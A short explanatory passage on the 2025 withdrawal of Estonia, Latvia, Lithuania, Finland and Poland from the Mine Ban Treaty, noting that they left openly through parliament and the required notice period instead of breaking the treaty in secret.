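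Countries that lose confidence in a treaty can also leave it openly. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would withdraw from the Mine Ban Treaty because they feared a Russian attack. Their departure weakened the ban and showed that it restrains states less when they feel threatened. But they went through their parliaments and gave the required six months' notice rather than stockpile mines in secret, so even governments that no longer wanted the rule treated it as binding until they had left.
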